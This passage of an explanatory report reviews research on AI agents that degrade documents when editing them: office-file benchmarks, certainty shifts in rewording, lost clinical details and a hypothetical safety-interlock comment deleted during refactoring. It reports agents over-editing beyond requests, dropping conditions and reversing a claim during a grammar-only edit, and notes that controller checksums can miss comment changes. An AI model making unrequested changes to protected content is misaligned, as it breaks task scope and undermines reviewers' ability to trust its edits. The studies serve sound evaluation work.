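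The paper's title, which says that language models corrupt your documents, attracted much discussion. Microsoft, where the researchers did the work, published a clarification describing DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool. It put the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions, which is consistent with the 25% average for the top three models. It also noted that the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model completed its task or whether the user was satisfied.

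Microsoft's main reservation was that commercial systems can add checking loops and tools designed for particular kinds of document. The researchers gave the models simple instructions and, in one experiment, basic tools for handling files and running Python, which didn't reduce the damage. The objection is fair, but Microsoft, which sells AI products for office work, gave no figures for how much checking loops and specialized tools help.

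The benchmark's need for reversible edits is a more serious limit for safety documents. "Tidy the language" can't be reliably reversed, because nobody can recover the original wording from the tidied version alone. The benchmark therefore leaves out the request that caused the problems in the mixing-tank procedure. It tests whether models preserve content when they rearrange and convert it, but gives little information about whether a warning keeps its force when they polish the wording.

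The method also can't separate damage in the forward edit from damage in the reversal. Real users seldom ask an agent to undo its work from the edited text alone, since they can restore the old file. But real procedures can be much longer than 5,000 tokens, and longer documents were damaged more. The 25% figure is therefore not a reliable forecast for a factory's files, and could be too high or too low.

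The newest models in the test date from early 2026, and their makers have since replaced them. There appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. Scores had been rising fast, so the newer models probably lose less, but the early results don't show how much less.

### OfficeEditBench: required changes and protected content

A later benchmark addresses two of these gaps by testing finished products with ordinary one-way requests. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) reports results, frozen in September 2026, for three products on OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. The products were OpenAI's Codex, ByteDance's Doubao and an office agent called WorkBuddy. The records for Codex include the model label gpt-6-sol, so at least some of this evidence comes from a newer generation of models than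 DELEGATE-52's.

Each task has a contract that lists what the product must change and what it must leave unchanged. In one task, an analyst wants to correct California's electricity total for January 2024 from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. The product must update the workbook, a chart in the presentation and the conclusions that depend on the figure. It must not change the raw source records or the data for other states and other months.

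A product under-edits if it corrects only the workbook, and over-edits, meaning it changes more than the request requires, if it makes all the required corrections but also rewrites the raw records. WorkBuddy did this task perfectly, so the requirements are achievable, though demanding.

A strict pass requires every check in the contract to succeed. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the checks, each worth 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the verdict is

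*A* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ,

so one failure makes the whole result 0. The strict passes were:

| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50) | 43 | 29 | 42 |
| Medium (70) | 37 | 35 | 44 |
| Hard (50) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each hard task involves a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document. On these tasks, the products returned a complete set of valid files 145 times out of 150 but never met the full contract, so a file that opens normally does not show that the edit is right.

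Some of this is because a strict pass requires passing every check. WorkBuddy's 50 hard tasks involved 1,987 checks, or about 40 per task. A product that passed each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 40 only 13% of the time. But the products were well short of 95%. Their average scores for the required changes on hard tasks were between 35 and 44 on a weighted scale of 0 to 100, and none of the scored results contained every required change.

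Their scores for preserving protected content were higher, at 73 to 83, but unrequested changes were common. Of the 145 complete sets of files, 128 failed a check on document text that should have stayed the same, including all 49 from Codex. Wu and Wu caution that these figures count failed tasks and don't measure how much text changed or how serious the changes were.

The easy tasks separate over-editing from under-editing more clearly. Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 tasks but met the full contract in only 42. The eight failures were all spreadsheets in which a hidden worksheet called "Lists" had become visible. Checking only the requested cells would have missed all eight. They seem to be the same error repeated, so treating them as separate errors would be misleading.

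Of the 33 medium tasks that WorkBuddy failed, eight had problems only with protected content, 11 only with the required changes, and 14 with both. An agent that learned simply to change less might fix the first eight but do worse on the others. In one failed task, WorkBuddy changed a rule so that a delay of 15 minutes or more counted as late, but left a flight with a 15-minute delay marked as on time in two other places.

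These results are a poor basis for ranking the products. The products ran under different conditions, some with retries, and Wu and Wu could not confirm for every run that the product had no access to the answers. The 50 hard tasks also share four sets of source material, so they are less varied than 50 unrelated tasks would be.

### The deadline that lost its condition

In one medium task, WorkBuddy made an error similar to one that could occur in a safety procedure. It was asked to change a deadline and correctly changed it to 30 days after acceptance. The original terms also required a compliant invoice. WorkBuddy was not asked to remove that condition, but Wu and Wu found it missing from both a paragraph and a table in the edited document.

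The same thing could easily happen to the tank. Suppose its test requirement reads "The tank shall be tested at 8.5 bar every 12 months, after the relief valve has been inspected." The engineer asks for a six-month interval, and the agent returns "The tank shall be tested at 8.5 bar every 6 months." The agent has kept the obligation word "shall" and the pressure but dropped the valve inspection. A reviewer who looks for the new interval will find it and may not notice the omission. A technician may then pressurise the tank without knowing whether the relief valve works.

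A patch that replaces only "12" with "6" would prevent this, but restricting the agent to the right sentence wouldn't, because the lost condition is inside the sentence that had to change. When only one value needs to change, it is sensible to ask the agent to replace just that value and to treat any other change to the sentence as a separate proposal.

A spreadsheet task went wrong in a similar way. WorkBuddy produced the right average but, according to the person who ran the test, replaced the formula with a fixed number, which wouldn't update when the source data changed. If a factory's spreadsheet calculates a pressure limit from the thickness of a tank wall, this kind of edit would leave the old limit in place after a new measurement showed that the wall had thinned.

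### Why a failed check is not a finding of harm

OfficeEditBench counts the lost invoice condition, the visible worksheet and the fixed number as failures, though a person would not consider them equally serious. A checking program applies the comparison someone wrote for it, and even a good comparison can reject acceptable work.

Wu and Wu describe two examples from Codex. In one, Codex put the exact figure of 20.075477 million megawatt-hours in a chart, and the program rejected it because it differed by 23 megawatt-hours from the reference answer, which was rounded to 20.0755 million. In the other, Codex noted that four cancelled flights were excluded, but the program checked for a particular Chinese phrase meaning "already excluded".

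No independent reviewers have yet compared the program's verdicts with their own. The score of 0 out of 150 therefore shows that no product met the full contract on a hard task, but some of the 150 results may still have been useful and safe.

People also do badly under strict scoring. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested nine people and six AI coding agents on restoring the formatting of objects in Word documents, such as tables and headers. They passed a task only if every setting that needed to change was correct. Even when the instructions listed each change, the people got 85% of the settings right but passed only 50% of the tasks.

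Across all three kinds of instruction, the people passed 42.5% of the tasks, while the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, passed 60.2%. Both got about 77% of the individual settings right, or slightly fewer. Readers therefore need a human result to tell whether a low strict pass rate means the agent did badly or the test was hard. OfficeEditBench reports no human result.

In the formatting test, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 passed 77% of tasks when the instructions pointed to another object to match, 63% when they spelled out each change, and 41% when it had to work out the right format from the document. A request such as "Make this warning match the one on page 3" may therefore work better than a list of fonts and margins, although the pattern didn't hold for every agent.

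Strict checks are better suited to text that a factory has decided to keep word for word, because any difference is then a reason to stop the release until the safety manager has looked at it.

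## Experiments on rewording: certainty, obligation and clinical instructions

An editing agent may reword most of a procedure as long as it preserves the meaning. The benchmarks on whole documents give little evidence about whether agents preserve meaning when they reword, because these benchmarks mostly use edits that a program can check.

Testing a rewording requires someone to compare the old text with the new and judge whether the meaning has changed. Researchers have done this with scientific findings, X-ray reports, student essays and hospital documents, but apparently not with lockout procedures, so the evidence for the mixing tank is indirect.

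### From "appears sound" to "is sound"

Rewording a sentence can make it sound more certain, even if it keeps every fact. Suppose an inspector looks at a repaired weld on a mixing tank and writes "The repaired weld appears sound." An AI agent shortens this to "The repaired weld is sound." The inspector expected somebody to test the weld, but someone who reads the shortened version may see no need to.

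Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this kind of change certainty distortion. Let c(*x*) be the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. If *x* is the original and *y* is the model's version, the shift is

δ = c(*y*) − c(*x*),

and a model's certainty distortion is the share of its rewrites in which δ is not zero. A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the original.

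Nobody can measure c directly, so the researchers estimated the shift with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts. The judge received both versions without labels, chose the one that sounded more certain, and rated the difference as slight or clear. When tested, its ratings matched the average opinion of human readers better than a typical reader's did. The results count slight and clear shifts equally, so a high figure can include many slight ones.

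Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences because they contained a hedge such as "suggests". The models also rewrote the findings as newspaper copy and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites with a shift in either direction.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified | Average |
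|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted the certainty of 48% of findings when asked to paraphrase them and 75% when asked to write news about them, partly because it used phrases such as "Scientists have discovered". People who wrote news articles about the same findings shifted the certainty in 24% of cases, but they had other aims and may have had more information.

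Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on scientific findings, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on X-ray sentences. Tentative sentences were affected most, with every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthening between half and three-quarters of the least certain scientific findings.

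Whether greater certainty is dangerous depends on the sentence. Warning that fumes "will" cause dizziness, when they only may, errs on the side of caution, but overstating a reassurance about a weld errs on the side of danger. The tank's hazard label became less certain when "causes" was changed to "can cause". Losses of certainty were less common than gains in these results, and a reviewer who checks only for exaggeration would miss them.

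Most of the five models are small, cheap versions, so the researchers repeated two of the tasks with larger ones. When paraphrasing X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 shifted 19% of them, compared with 26% for the small model from the same company, and Claude Opus 4.7 shifted 27%, compared with 29%. On news, the larger Claude model shifted 56%, down from 75% for the small one, but the larger GPT model did not improve on its small counterpart. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

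The rates were much lower when the models rewrote complete X-ray reports. The judge found a shift in 2% to 5% of the sentences it could match with the original. This task may be closer to ordinary editing, but the researchers had not checked this version of the judge as thoroughly against human readers. Even at 2%, a procedure with 100 sentences would contain two shifts on average. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced these shifts but did not eliminate them.

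### "Fix the grammar only"

Belem and colleagues let their models reword everything. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking for narrower edits preserves the meaning.

Abdulhai and colleagues used essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each first draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. They asked for changes ranging from a general revision to "minimal" edits and grammar corrections that left the content alone. They could then compare the models' edits with the students' own revisions.

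Their main measure uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. The researchers reduced each list to two coordinates. If *e*(1) and *e*(2) are the positions of the first and second drafts, the movement is

*e*(2) − *e*(1),

which they drew as an arrow. Its length shows how far the essay moved.

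The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed towards the same area of the chart, which contained no human essays. Essays moved most when a model completed or expanded them, but they still moved considerably when the request was only for grammar fixes or minimal edits. The students, even though they were free to change their arguments, moved their essays less than the models did.

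The arrows are weaker evidence about meaning than they look. They have no natural unit, so they can't be converted into a percentage of essays whose claims changed. Embeddings also respond to style, so a switch from chatty to formal English could move an essay without changing its argument. A more serious problem for safety text is that a change in meaning may barely move the embedding. "The stop button isolates the motor" and "The stop button does not isolate the motor" would probably sit close together on such a chart.

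The expert comments also complicate the result. Some concerned claims and evidence, so a model that received them with a request to fix only the grammar had conflicting instructions. The comments cannot fully explain the models' changes, though, because the models changed the essays' emotional wording even more without the comments.

The researchers also compared word frequencies. Let P(*w*) be the share of the first draft made up of the word *w*, let Q(*w*) be its share of the revision, and let M be the average of P and Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

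JSD = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where D(P ‖ M) = Σ P(*w*) log₂ [P(*w*) / M(*w*)].

The score is 0 if both drafts use the same words equally often. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, which changed the wording least of the three models, averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

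Word counts are better at detecting heavy rewriting than a single bad substitution. In a 200-word procedure where "shall" appears once, changing it to "should" gives a divergence of only 0.005. If a company set its alert threshold at the level of ordinary human revision, this change would not trigger it.

One published example is more worrying than the averages. A student had concluded that, since the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, so the reason now contradicted the conclusion. It also deleted "perhaps". The example shows that a model can reverse a claim even when asked to correct grammar, but the researchers chose it to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

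### What repeated rewriting adds

A procedure may go through dozens of edits, each normally starting from the latest version. DELEGATE-52 measured how content degrades over such a series of edits. Studies of repeated rewording add some detail about how a sentence's meaning drifts.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate short texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined because slabs had fallen off his vehicle and written off a £50,000 car. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 repeatedly translated it into Thai and back. By the tenth round, the story described a bus receiving a $50,000 fine, and by the fiftieth, it described the bus receiving $50,000 in compensation.

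The figure 50,000 survived all 100 rounds, while its currency, its purpose and the vehicle it concerned all changed.

Thai was the worst language to translate through, doing far more damage than French, German or Dutch. The decline was steepest when two models took turns and each round passed through four other languages. After ten rounds, the original still supported only about 5% of the claims in the text.

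In a separate test, the models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles in English under instructions to preserve their full meaning. The wording drifted quickly, while factual accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. The study dates from February 2025 and used models with seven to nine billion parameters, so its rates are a poor guide to current products. It is more useful for showing how small changes can accumulate.

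A year later, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, described the process mathematically. Each new version depends on the current version and the request, but not on anything earlier. This gives a simple reason why lost meaning tends to stay lost. Let X and Y be the probabilities of different sentences appearing in two files, and let P be the rewriting step. With D as in the word-frequency formula,

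D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y).

Rewriting two files in the same way can never make them easier to tell apart. Suppose one factory's procedure says "The tank shall be tested every 12 months" and another's says "should be tested". If a model rewrites both as "Test the tank every 12 months", nobody can tell from the new sentence which test was compulsory.

Geng and colleagues ran the process on the opening sentences of book summaries, film scripts and news articles. When the models always chose the highest-scoring next token, they usually fell into a loop. One kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With a normal amount of randomness, GPT-4o mini averaged 24 to 31 different versions of a sentence in 50 rounds. In a longer run, about two-thirds or more of the sentences were still changing into new versions between rounds 451 and 500.

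Those counts don't distinguish a harmless synonym from a reversed instruction, because the researchers looked for exact repeats and general similarity. Text that settles into a loop can also be inaccurate, for example if a model drops a condition in the first round and then repeats the shorter sentence indefinitely.

Certainty is a better test of whether drift has a direction. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain than the original hardly changed, so the extra rounds mostly made sentences sound more certain.

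Nearly all the distortion of scientific findings happened in the first round. Belem and colleagues note that the X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words, which gave the models more to remove in later rounds, but they did not show that this caused the difference.

The growth was slower than simple arithmetic would suggest. If each round independently strengthened 20% of the sentences that earlier rounds had spared, and nothing ever reversed a change, the total after five rounds would be

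1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Some sentences evidently resist change, perhaps because they had no hedge to lose.

Reducing randomness is not a reliable fix. Mohamed and colleagues found that, with almost no randomness, factual accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. Belem and colleagues found that removing randomness increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%. The studies used different models and tasks, but their results suggest that a setting that helps preserve facts could also make hedges disappear faster.

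### "Shall", "should" and the missing experiment

Results about certainty don't fully apply to obligation words, which set how binding an instruction is. The word "may" expresses doubt in "The pipe may be hot" but gives permission in "Trained staff may enter", and a model could handle one use well and the other badly.

No published experiment appears to measure how often language models change "shall" to "should" when they edit a text. The closest large study, *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), counted obligation words in text that models had written from scratch. In every collection, AI text contained fewer of these words overall than human text, but the pattern varied by word. The rates below are per 10,000 words, averaged over two collections, one of narratives and one of answers to questions.

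| Phrase | AI text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| must | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| need to | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| should | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| have to | 1.7 | 5.3 |

Hart and colleagues did not count "shall", and much of the human text was informal. If a model edited according to these habits, it might be more likely to turn "should" into "must" than the reverse. That would make a recommendation compulsory, which is a different mistake from the one in the tank's test requirement. But a model's habits in its own prose may be a poor guide to how it edits someone else's. The figures mostly describe older OpenAI models, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 also used far fewer obligation words than people did in short stories.

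*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that models were much less likely to judge that a sentence described an obligation when it used weaker wording than "must" or "have to", even where the situation did involve a duty. If an edit changes "must" to "should" in a test requirement, an agent later asked to list all the factory's compulsory tests may therefore leave that test out.

A model can also turn a permission into an obligation. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes a system that converts legal text into formal rules. Under an early prompt, the system changed a rule that permitted a company to close a customer's complaint into one that required the company to close it. The error did not recur under later prompts. This was a single case, and the system was translating text into logic rules rather than editing it.

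An experiment that counted only obligation words would miss requirements weakened by an added qualifier. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark for checking contracts, includes the requirement that contractors "must comply with local zoning laws" and an altered version in which they "must make reasonable efforts to comply". The word "must" remains, but a contractor can now defend breaking a zoning law by citing reasonable efforts. The researchers wrote these changes to test whether models could find them, so they are not evidence that models make them. The equivalent for the tank would be "shall be tested every 12 months where practicable".

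Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by collecting sentences with known obligation words, asking several agents to tidy them, and counting how often those words change. They would need a large sample to show that the risk is low. If *n* independent edits produce no such changes, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. In the invented cost calculation for the lockout warning, editing broke even at one changed meaning in 2,500 edits if reviewers missed half of such changes. Showing that an agent is at least that reliable would take about 7,500 edits with no changed meanings.

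### Injectable medicines in British hospitals

Hospital drug guidelines are more like the tank's procedure than essays are. Nurses follow them during risky tasks, often under time pressure, and a wrong unit can injure a patient. The online Injectable Medicines Guide of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has instructions for staff on preparing and giving each drug.

In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) used GPT-4 (first released in 2023) to rewrite 20 clinical guidelines. They told the model to make the text clearer without changing the content. Three intensive care pharmacists then compared the original and rewritten versions of 153 subsections, looking for differences that mattered clinically.

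| Problem | Subsections where at least one pharmacist found it | Where all three found it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 30 (20%) | 8 |
| Change in meaning | 18 (12%) | 0 |
| Addition | 7 (5%) | 0 |

Only two of the 20 guidelines drew no objections. GPT-4 had sometimes dropped a whole subsection and sometimes a single detail, such as the information for one of several doses. Some changes made a possible side effect sound probable or softened a safety warning. GPT-4 had also made two plain errors, changing "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "mg/mL", a concentration, to "mg", an amount.

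No change in meaning appears in all three pharmacists' lists, so at least one experienced reviewer must have failed to record the swap between low and high blood pressure as a change in meaning, despite having both versions and being explicitly told to look for differences. Sixteen of the 18 changes appear in only one pharmacist's list. Some of those may have been matters of opinion, but the blood pressure swap was not. A factory that relies on one engineer to approve a rewritten procedure is likely to miss some errors.

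The researchers caused some of the omissions themselves. They had misread an earlier recommendation and told GPT-4 to remove information about the size of infusion bags. Half of the 12 comments about omissions from the dilution instructions concerned bag volume. GPT-4 was following instructions in those cases, so the 20% figure would presumably be somewhat lower without them. A factory manager could make the same mistake by turning a vague wish for shorter procedures into a rule and running it on every file.

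Jones and colleagues had also told GPT-4 to keep its version at least 0.9 similar to the original, on a scale where 1 is identical. GPT-4 has no way to calculate that score, and three of the guidelines scored below 0.9. The guideline for amiodarone, a heart drug, was one of the four that drew the most objections, even though it scored 0.95.

In return, the text became slightly easier to read. Its score on one standard formula, which estimates the years of education a reader needs, fell from 12.3 to 12.0, while its score on another did not change significantly. The pharmacists found the new version easier to understand in 26 of 60 ratings and the old one easier in 11, but noted that GPT-4 had sometimes made a passage clearer by leaving things out.

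In an earlier study that Jones and colleagues cite, researchers watched people use guidelines and fixed whatever caused trouble. Staff then gave 2.5 times as many injections without error. For two drugs, guidelines revised this way also had better readability scores than GPT-4's versions. The experiment measured a drawback of the GPT-4 guidelines, but nobody has tested whether they would reduce medication errors or add to them.

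### Simplifying hospital letters for patients

The benefit of rewording is easier to see when the original was written for someone other than its reader. German hospitals must give patients a discharge summary, but doctors write it mainly for other doctors. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) used two methods to simplify 20 such summaries from heart patients with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Twelve doctors rated the results.

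| | Whole summary at once | One section at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors agreed it was correct | 85% | 80% |
| Complete | 78% | 92% |
| Harmless | 83% | 88% |
| Understandable for patients | 88% | 97% |
| Median length (original: 287 words) | 382 words | 866 words |

Each percentage comes from 60 ratings, and the differences between the methods could be due to chance. Still, the longer versions suggest why completeness and brevity conflict. When the model reworded the document one section at a time, it had room to explain each term and apparently left less out, but the patient received three times as much to read. An agent told to shorten a document has an incentive to explain less and leave more out.

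In 12% to 17% of ratings, the doctor did not agree that the simplified summary was harmless. These figures include neutral answers, and nobody followed the patients, so they don't measure how often the summaries caused harm. The doctors' comments mentioned misleading information and findings that the model had explained insensitively.

Doctors are also poor judges of whether a patient will understand a text, and language models seem to be no better. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compared four models' answers with those of 99 members of the public. The models overestimated how easily people could find information, especially in longer summaries. For three summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it almost certain that readers would find particular facts, while most of the people said the facts were unclear or that they didn't know. A company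 should therefore be wary of an agent's claim that its new wording is easier to follow.

Direct tests on readers support rewriting more strongly. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* describes two studies in which people read either a conventional letter or one that GPT-4 had written to be accessible, then answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. The median score was 4 with the AI letter and 2 with the conventional one among 341 adults, and 4 and 3 respectively among 791 medical and nursing students.

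The researchers assigned the letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, which is not true randomisation but is unlikely to explain so large a gap. More importantly, each group read only one letter, so the result may depend on how bad the conventional letter was. A comprehension score also can't show whether a letter left out something the patient needed, because it only measures how well people understood what the letter included.

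Accuracy was a problem even when the text was short and concerned a single drug. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026) asked 62 Brazilian health professionals to assess instructions that ChatGPT-4.0 and Llama 3.1 8B had written to accompany prescriptions. Both models were well behind those of late 2026. In 15 of 66 ratings for ChatGPT and 19 of 66 for Llama, reviewers judged that the instructions could lead to incorrect use of the medicine.

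The models made these errors while writing new instructions from prescription data, not while altering an approved text. The errors are still relevant to a common remedy, giving the model an authoritative source. When Llama could also consult the official patient leaflets, its overall quality score rose from 67 to 80 out of 100, though the difference could be due to chance. The number of times raters warned of incorrect use stayed at 19.

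## Studies of coding agents, and what they imply for interlock comments

Hospital staff use drug guidelines every day, so someone might notice a bad rewrite. A comment in a machine's control program gets far less attention, because it doesn't affect how the controller runs, technicians seldom see it, and an engineer may not need it for years.

The AI systems most likely to edit interlock comments are coding agents, which read a project's files, change them and run its tests. Researchers have measured how much unnecessary code these agents write, how often they fail to remove old code, and how accurately they describe their changes. Most of these measurements depend on running the program, so they give little information about comments.

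### What an interlock comment adds

An engineer could work out the first sentence of the tank's comment, about the hatch switch, from the code. The second, "Someone may be inside the tank", states the hazard, which appears nowhere in the code. A fuller comment would also cite the document behind the rule, such as a hazard study, so that a later engineer could check whether the reason still applies.

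Language models are fairly good at writing comments when the code already contains the information they need. In *LLMCup*, Ge, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had models update comments after programmers changed the code. In one example, a function that had returned a list of names was changed to return true or false. GPT-4o's comment correctly stated what the function now returned, while the programmers' own updated comment left this out. On average, human raters preferred the models' updated comments.

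GPT-4o could read the right answer in the new code. But code doesn't show which hazard study required a hatch switch, or whether the factory added the switch after an accident. If an edit removes the comment containing that information, no later model can recover it from the program.

### How a harmless refactoring leads to a dangerous one

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what the program does. Suppose the tank's controller runs the line below, which omits the stop button and other details. Its comment is a fuller version of the original.

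```
// Agitator must not start unless the hatch switch is closed.
// Someone may be inside the tank. See hazard study 14, item 3.
AgitatorRun := StartPressed AND BatchReady AND HatchClosed;
```

BatchReady becomes true when the tank finishes filling, which requires a closed hatch. It then stays true until an operator ends the batch. An engineer asks a coding agent to simplify the program without changing its behaviour, and gets this:

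```
// Agitator start: hatch switch.
StartAllowed := BatchReady AND HatchClosed;
AgitatorRun := StartPressed AND StartAllowed;
```

Both versions give the same result for all eight combinations of the three true-or-false inputs, so any test of the agitator's behaviour that passed before the edit will pass after it.

A year later, a second editor, human or AI, looks for duplicate checks. The program can't set BatchReady unless the hatch is closed, so checking the hatch again looks redundant, and the comment gives no reason to keep the check. The editor deletes it:

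```
AgitatorRun := StartPressed AND BatchReady;
```

| Situation when somebody presses start | With the hatch check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch closed since before filling | Agitator starts | Agitator starts |
| Hatch open, tank never filled | No start | No start |
| Hatch opened after filling | No start | Agitator starts |

Suppose the paddle jams, and the operators drain the tank without ending the batch. A technician opens the hatch and climbs in while BatchReady is still true. Somebody presses start, and the agitator turns. A lock on the isolator would have prevented this, but the tidied lockout warning no longer requires one.

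The second editor's tests would miss the problem if they covered only the first two rows. A test for the third row would protect the check better than any comment, because it would fail as soon as somebody removed the check. But an engineer has to know about the hazard to write that test, and the next engineer has to know about it to see why the test must stay.

Even the full comment might not have saved the check, because editors sometimes ignore comments and comments go out of date. But the full comment would have given the second editor a reason to stop and a document to look up.

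### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as chemical manufacturing. An interlock on a hatch with a moving paddle behind it may instead come under machinery standards such as ISO 13849, and an interlock that only protects the motor from damage may not come under any of these standards.

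IEC 61508-3, the part on software, requires a coding standard with rules for documenting source code. Where practicable, the code should name its author, describe what it does, list its inputs and outputs, and include its change history. Under IEC 61511, engineers should also be able to trace the program back to the safety requirements it implements.

Neither standard requires a comment beside every interlock explaining why the interlock is there. A factory can keep the reasons in a separate specification, as long as engineers can find the right entry from the code. If the reference to hazard study 14 is the only link between the code and the specification, deleting it means engineers can no longer trace the code to the reasons, even though the study is still on file.

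The rules for changes are stricter. Under clause 7.8 of IEC 61508-3, a change to safety software needs an authorised request that describes the change, the reason for it and the hazards it could affect. Engineers then analyse the change's impact, return to the development stage it affects, and verify the result. Clause 17 of IEC 61511-1 likewise requires authorisation and an impact analysis before anyone modifies a safety system, including its program. "Simplify the program" would be a poor request under either standard, because it doesn't specify a particular change or any hazard.

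A shortened comment could still be approved, because the engineer who analyses the edit's impact could correctly conclude that the interlock works as before and needs no further tests. The missing text matters at the next change, when somebody has to list the hazards that removing the hatch check could affect.

### Whether a safety signature covers comments

Engineers can also catch changes with the programming software for safety controllers, which computes a checksum or signature, a short value derived from the project. They compare it with the value they recorded at approval. If the value covers comments, a shortened interlock comment should cause a mismatch.

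PLCnext Engineer, Phoenix Contact's programming software, recalculates the checksum for a program's variables after any change to the variables table "except editing a comment", according to its *Verification Mark for SNOLD Networks*. An agent could therefore delete a note about the hatch switch from that table without changing the checksum.

Even so, PLCnext Engineer's *Safety-related Project Modifications* describes checksums as the only valid basis for reliably detecting safety-related changes, and tells engineers that identical checksums mean nobody has modified that part of the project. Schneider Electric's *Comparing Projects* gives the same advice for a different product. This advice makes sense if "modified" refers to what the controller does, but an engineer who takes it to include the comments could be wrong.

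Schneider's software also has a comparison tool that highlights changed comments in graphical code, but it doesn't cover description worksheets, a natural place for a long explanation of an interlock. Schneider classifies the tool as T1 under IEC 61508 because its results must not contribute to the running program. An agent that rewrites control code could hardly qualify as T1, so a factory would have to do more to justify using one on safety logic.

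Rockwell Automation's guidance suggests that editing a comment might change the safety signature, but doesn't settle the matter. *Settings that Do Not Affect the Safety Signature* lists three kinds of change, all to the controller's slot or network settings, and comments are not among them. The company's *GuardLogix Controllers User Manual* (2012) also forbids editing the safety part of a program while a signature exists, so an agent could not quietly alter that part of an approved project.

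The comment's location in the project may matter more. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Signature* explains that the signature covers the whole safety part of a project and nothing in the standard part. If the factory programmed the hatch check as standard logic, the signature protects neither the check nor its comment.

A signature that ignores comments can also make a changed comment less likely to be reviewed. Rockwell Automation's *Archive Safety Signature Reports for Audit* notes that a company may skip revalidating elements whose signatures haven't changed, if its validation plan allows this. ABB's manual for the AC500-S controller is stricter. It says that any change to the safety parts after a certain point will produce a new checksum and require engineers to restart the commissioning checklist. The checksum is for the compiled program that the controller loads, so editing a comment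 may not change it, even though "any change" literally includes comments.

A displayed checksum can miss changes to code as well as to comments. Lenze's support notice *c250-S* reports that the displayed checksum and program length stay the same when someone disables safety code by turning it into a comment. Lenze calls this a display error, and the controller runs the altered program. A factory can test its own system by changing one comment in a copy of a project and comparing the signatures.

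### How much agents over-edit code

To measure over-editing, researchers need to know how small the edit could have been. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions. They therefore knew the smallest repair in advance, and in half the tasks it changed a single token.

In one task, a one-line correction would have passed all five tests. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. Its version passed the same five tests, so a benchmark that counts only passes would score the two repairs equally.

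Let *C* be the function with the bug, *G* the smallest repair and *M* the model's repair. If d is the share of tokens that differ between two versions, the excess is

*E* = d(*M*, *C*) − d(*G*, *C*).

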